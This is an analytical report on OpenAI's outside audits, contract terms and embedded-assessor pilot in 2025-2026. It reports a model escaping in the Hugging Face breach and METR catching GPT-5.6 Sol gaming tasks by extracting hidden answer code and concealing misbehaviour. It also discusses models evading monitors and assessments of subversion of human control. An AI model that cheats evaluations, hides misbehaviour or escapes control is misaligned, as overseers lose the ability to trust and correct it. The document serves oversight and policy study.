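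On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the breach and, separately, preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI also paused training for about two weeks and made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing.

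That monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. His admission weakens the case for relying on OpenAI's internal judgement about capabilities, which had also been central to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model to receive that designation. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It evidently had not, since the announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI described stronger safeguards for Astra, but a compliance audit could have established whether it specified them in time and whether the pause in training amounted to the halt that version 2 required.

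The April 2025 framework is the latest known version as of early December 2026, so it still sets OpenAI's formal terms for outside verification. OpenAI's 18 November overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers safeguards such as isolated test environments and monitoring.

Outsiders also had trouble finding out who was doing the internal work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company said the team remained. An auditor could have asked for the staffing records and interviewed the people concerned.

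### The bills OpenAI endorsed in September

OpenAI set out its new position on legislation on 9 September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called on Congress to pass mandatory safety rules. He also endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature and were on their way to Governor Gavin Newsom.

Two of the bills concern the auditors themselves. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and follow rules on independence, transparency and accountability. Brundage and colleagues had recommended a similar system in January, with an accreditation programme and a body to oversee auditors. Such laws could make audits more credible, but as Lehane described them, neither bill would require OpenAI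 to hire an auditor.

The other two bills address narrower dangers. SB 1119 would require independent audits, parental controls and other protections for companion chatbots used by children and teenagers. AB 1864 would require companies that synthesise genes or sell gene-synthesis equipment to follow federal screening standards.

OpenAI most clearly supported mandatory audits of frontier developers when it backed independent audits in a Massachusetts safety bill that was still under consideration. Lehane also listed Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act among the measures OpenAI had supported. He did not describe what they contained, but urged states to converge on the safeguards they had in common.

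SB 53 is on the same list, although Fortune reported that OpenAI had lobbied against it in 2025. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to make the law stricter. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills it now supported, without specifying which ones. He attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities".

OpenAI still prefers federal rules. Lehane wanted the federal government to require "independent technical assessments" because it could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls for public institutions that can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. A technical assessment could cover only a model's capabilities and safeguards, without checking whether the company followed its own framework.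 But Lehane also wanted "independent verification" to help replace a system in which the leading laboratories largely set their own rules, and such verification could include a compliance audit.

OpenAI has also worked on the standards that auditors would need. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains that OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which aims to turn international standards into practical criteria that third parties can check. A company could meet these standards and still break a stricter promise of its own, so an auditor would have to check for compliance with both.

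### Why OpenAI changed its position

Lehane still argued that the federal government is better placed to oversee frontier AI, one of OpenAI's main arguments against SB 1047, but he no longer used this to oppose state laws. OpenAI had warned in 2024 of a patchwork of conflicting rules, but Lehane now thought states could agree on a baseline for Congress to adopt later, which he called "reverse federalism". He also dropped the warning that state regulation would slow innovation, and argued that people would be reluctant to adopt AI they did not trust.

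An expert quoted by Fortune thought that OpenAI might want to prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also protect its lead by making it harder for others to compete. Fortune added that the campaign could help the company show regulators and investors that it favoured safety after the Hugging Face breach. Lehane tried to address the concern about competition by proposing that the rules apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, which would exempt most start-ups but not a newcomer that developed frontier models.

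OpenAI could have several of these motives at once. A company that expects to be audited has a legitimate reason to want its rivals audited too, and a law requiring audits might also strengthen its market position. The timing does not help distinguish between the explanations, because the breach and the evidence about Astra emerged within weeks of each other.

### The White House accord

OpenAI has also agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

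It is not yet clear what the auditor will check. The auditor might compare OpenAI's decisions with the Preparedness Framework, which would be a compliance audit, or might only test models or review security. It is also unclear whether the outside assessors whom OpenAI agreed in November to place inside the company could serve as the auditor.

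## What outside assessors may see and publish, November 2025 to December 2026

On 19 November 2025, a year before agreeing to place assessors inside the company, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also describes three forms of assessment. In an independent evaluation, an outside group applies its own methods to an early version of a model before release. In expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic tasks from their field. For GPT-5, they devised biological scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert. In a methodology review, assessors examine OpenAI's tests and results instead of running new tests.

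The methodology review most resembles the audit promised in the beta Preparedness Framework, because an auditor could have satisfied that clause by checking OpenAI's methods. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, which it released with open weights. It had fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to test whether the model could reach the High threshold in areas such as biology or hacking. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so reviewers spent several weeks studying the evidence and recommending changes. OpenAI adopted some of them and published its reasons for rejecting others. The reviewers affected how OpenAI measured the risk, but they did not check how it decided to release the model.

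### The 2025 contract terms

By default, OpenAI gives testers models that it intends for the public or considers ready for production. It grants deeper access when it thinks a test needs it. For GPT-5, some groups received versions with fewer safeguards, and several could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI offers to compensate every assessor with money or free use of its models, though some decline, and it never makes compensation depend on the result. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an assessor who hopes to work with OpenAI again still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

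The publication terms are stricter. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contract extracts do not limit it to those grounds. They also define confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models, anything the assessor discovered by using them, and the terms of the contract itself. An assessor who found a dangerous behaviour just before a launch would generally need OpenAI's permission to warn the public.

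Testers may still disclose what a law or court order requires, and in one extract most of the secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets. A model also stops counting as non-public once OpenAI releases it. The restrictions therefore most affect findings about models that the company keeps for its own use.

### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up its Codex coding software. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier exercise, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That exercise assessed whole companies rather than single models. The participants shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, then approved what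 METR could disclose.

METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol reliably because it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success. It still concluded that the model fell short of the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR gave an outside opinion on a framework classification, much like the grades the beta's auditors would have checked, but it had not audited the tests behind OpenAI's own classification.

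METR disclosed at the start of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would cover confidentiality and intellectual property, not conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

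The published report describes a model that cheated and concealed misbehaviour, which is some evidence that OpenAI does not use its veto to suppress unwelcome findings. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would not veto a finding that could delay a launch.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught the model misbehaving and that the company had shared the incidents. It would worry more if later models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to evade the monitors. METR argued that an evaluator needs deep access to a developer's internal systems to rule that out, which traditional pre-release testing does not provide.

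### "Employee-like access" and the September principles

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By then, details of the Hugging Face breach had alarmed people in the field, and Anthropic had said it would set up its own programme.

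Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access. According to Apollo, testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. And some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, which testers cannot learn from the model alone. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and so had an interest in the argument, but the last point would hold whoever did the evaluating.

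On 22 September, OpenAI published its principles for third-party assessments, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the document contains four areas for assessment and seven principles for carrying it out. The document defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, built from such claims, that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. A safety case must state its assumptions, uncertainties and the remaining risk.

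The first of the four areas is independent assessment of safety cases, covering training, evaluation, internal use and release. OpenAI also wants assessors to try to defeat its safeguards with "grey box" access, meaning some knowledge of how the protections work. They would test, for example, whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaks and stop a model from giving significant help with cyber or biological attacks. OpenAI also proposes authorised testing, under realistic conditions, of how AI agents interact with access controls and sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents.

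The part closest to a compliance audit is the question of whether the team followed the conditions in its safety case. If a safety case for a training run assumed that a monitor would be on throughout, an assessor could inspect the records to see whether it was. The assessor would be checking OpenAI's conduct against the safety case, which OpenAI also writes, and not necessarily against the Preparedness Framework. A team could meet every condition of its safety case even if leadership had skipped a step that the framework required, such as review by the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

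Under the principles, developers could request redactions and would have time to fix a problem before assessors published it. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a broken promise, where it mostly protects the company.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, welcomes the industry's commitments but warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight.

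### The dismissed researchers

Between Altman's promise and the pilot, OpenAI fired three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential information with METR. NPR reported that the three later said they worried OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face breach.

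Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the dismissals exposed the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and approaches the case from their side. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing confidentiality, and could hardly give outsiders deep access otherwise. But whether or not the accusation was justified, employees who have seen colleagues dismissed in such a dispute may hesitate to volunteer information to an assessor.

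### The four embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations would mainly examine alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and the safeguards around models during training and internal use. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

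Apollo has the broadest task. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that a team of six would spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control. OpenAI gave Apollo four claims to assess: that training did not encourage subversion, that rigorous tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, and conversations with researchers.

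METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. METR can sample checkpoints from the run and study the model's task attempts and the monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within those limits. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitors.

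Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). It will have access to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, along with raw chains of thought, many transcripts and safety case documents, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

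Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will analyse model internals to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work, and cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work offers the public little independent assurance, though it may well make the models safer.

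### Rules for talking, disputes and publishing

OpenAI's protocols for the pilot cover publication, disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with employees. The assessors describe in their announcements how several of these rules apply to them.

Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule guards against publishing rumours, but it gives OpenAI considerable control over testimony that no document can confirm.

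Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It takes disagreements first to its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

The protocols include disclosures and cool-off periods to limit conflicts of interest, measures that Brundage and colleagues had also recommended for auditors. Transluce is not accepting payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Each member of the Transluce team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

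The publication rules improve on those in the 2025 contracts. Transluce has editorial control of its report, and Apollo will publish two. OpenAI can ask either group to redact confidential information, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding only because the finding is unfavourable. Both groups can explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo can also describe the conditions of its work, whereas the terms of the earlier contracts were confidential.

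Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, so the directors could learn of a danger in such a model while the public could not. This is a serious limit, because one of the main arguments for embedding assessors was that models can be dangerous before release.

### The argument over access

Critics told NPR that the pilot fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She considered interviews important because employees can point out what outsiders miss. None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly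 walk back".

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Ahmad said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use.

Access to unreleased models and training records goes well beyond what most earlier testers received, but it falls short of what an employee has. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. The lack of standards gives OpenAI a reason to start small, but it does not explain why Altman promised more.

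In early December, Apollo and OpenAI began to argue publicly over whether Apollo was getting even the narrower access in the announcement. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and objected to Apollo trying to influence a decision while talks continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo and judged the access insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess.

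Chen's reference to "initial" access leaves room for OpenAI to provide more. But it is hard to see how access to part of one model's training could let Apollo establish that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo already had reservations before this dispute because it thought the agreed terms fell short of what a credible embedded assessment requires.

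### From the beta's audit clause to the pilot

| Question | Beta audit clause, 2023 | Contract terms, 2025 | Embedded pilot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scope? | OpenAI fixed the subject as test results and safeguards; the SAG set the timing, and leadership or the board could request an audit | OpenAI decides which work to invite; independent evaluators choose their methods | OpenAI and the assessor agree it; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more access, and METR sets priorities within one training run |
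| What do outsiders see? | Enough to reproduce findings or review methodology | Mostly models ready for release, with deeper access where OpenAI thinks a test needs it | Selected internal models, training records and monitoring data |
| Whom may they question? | No provision | No right to interview staff in the published terms | Some assessors may question staff; Apollo needs OpenAI's prior approval |
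| Who controls publication? | OpenAI, with no duty to publish | OpenAI, through written approval | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports; OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |
| Do they check compliance with the framework? | Partly: whether OpenAI reported its results accurately | No | Not as an assigned task |

The pilot gives outsiders a closer view of OpenAI's work than the 2025 terms usually did, and more freedom to describe it. But the assessors are studying how models behave and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors would catch misbehaviour. They might come across a breach of the Preparedness Framework, for example in the safety case documents open to Transluce, but their assignments do not include checking whether the SAG received the evidence it needed or whether leadership followed its advice. OpenAI's September principles already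 include a question about whether teams follow their safety cases, so OpenAI could extend that question to the framework in the assessments planned for 2027.
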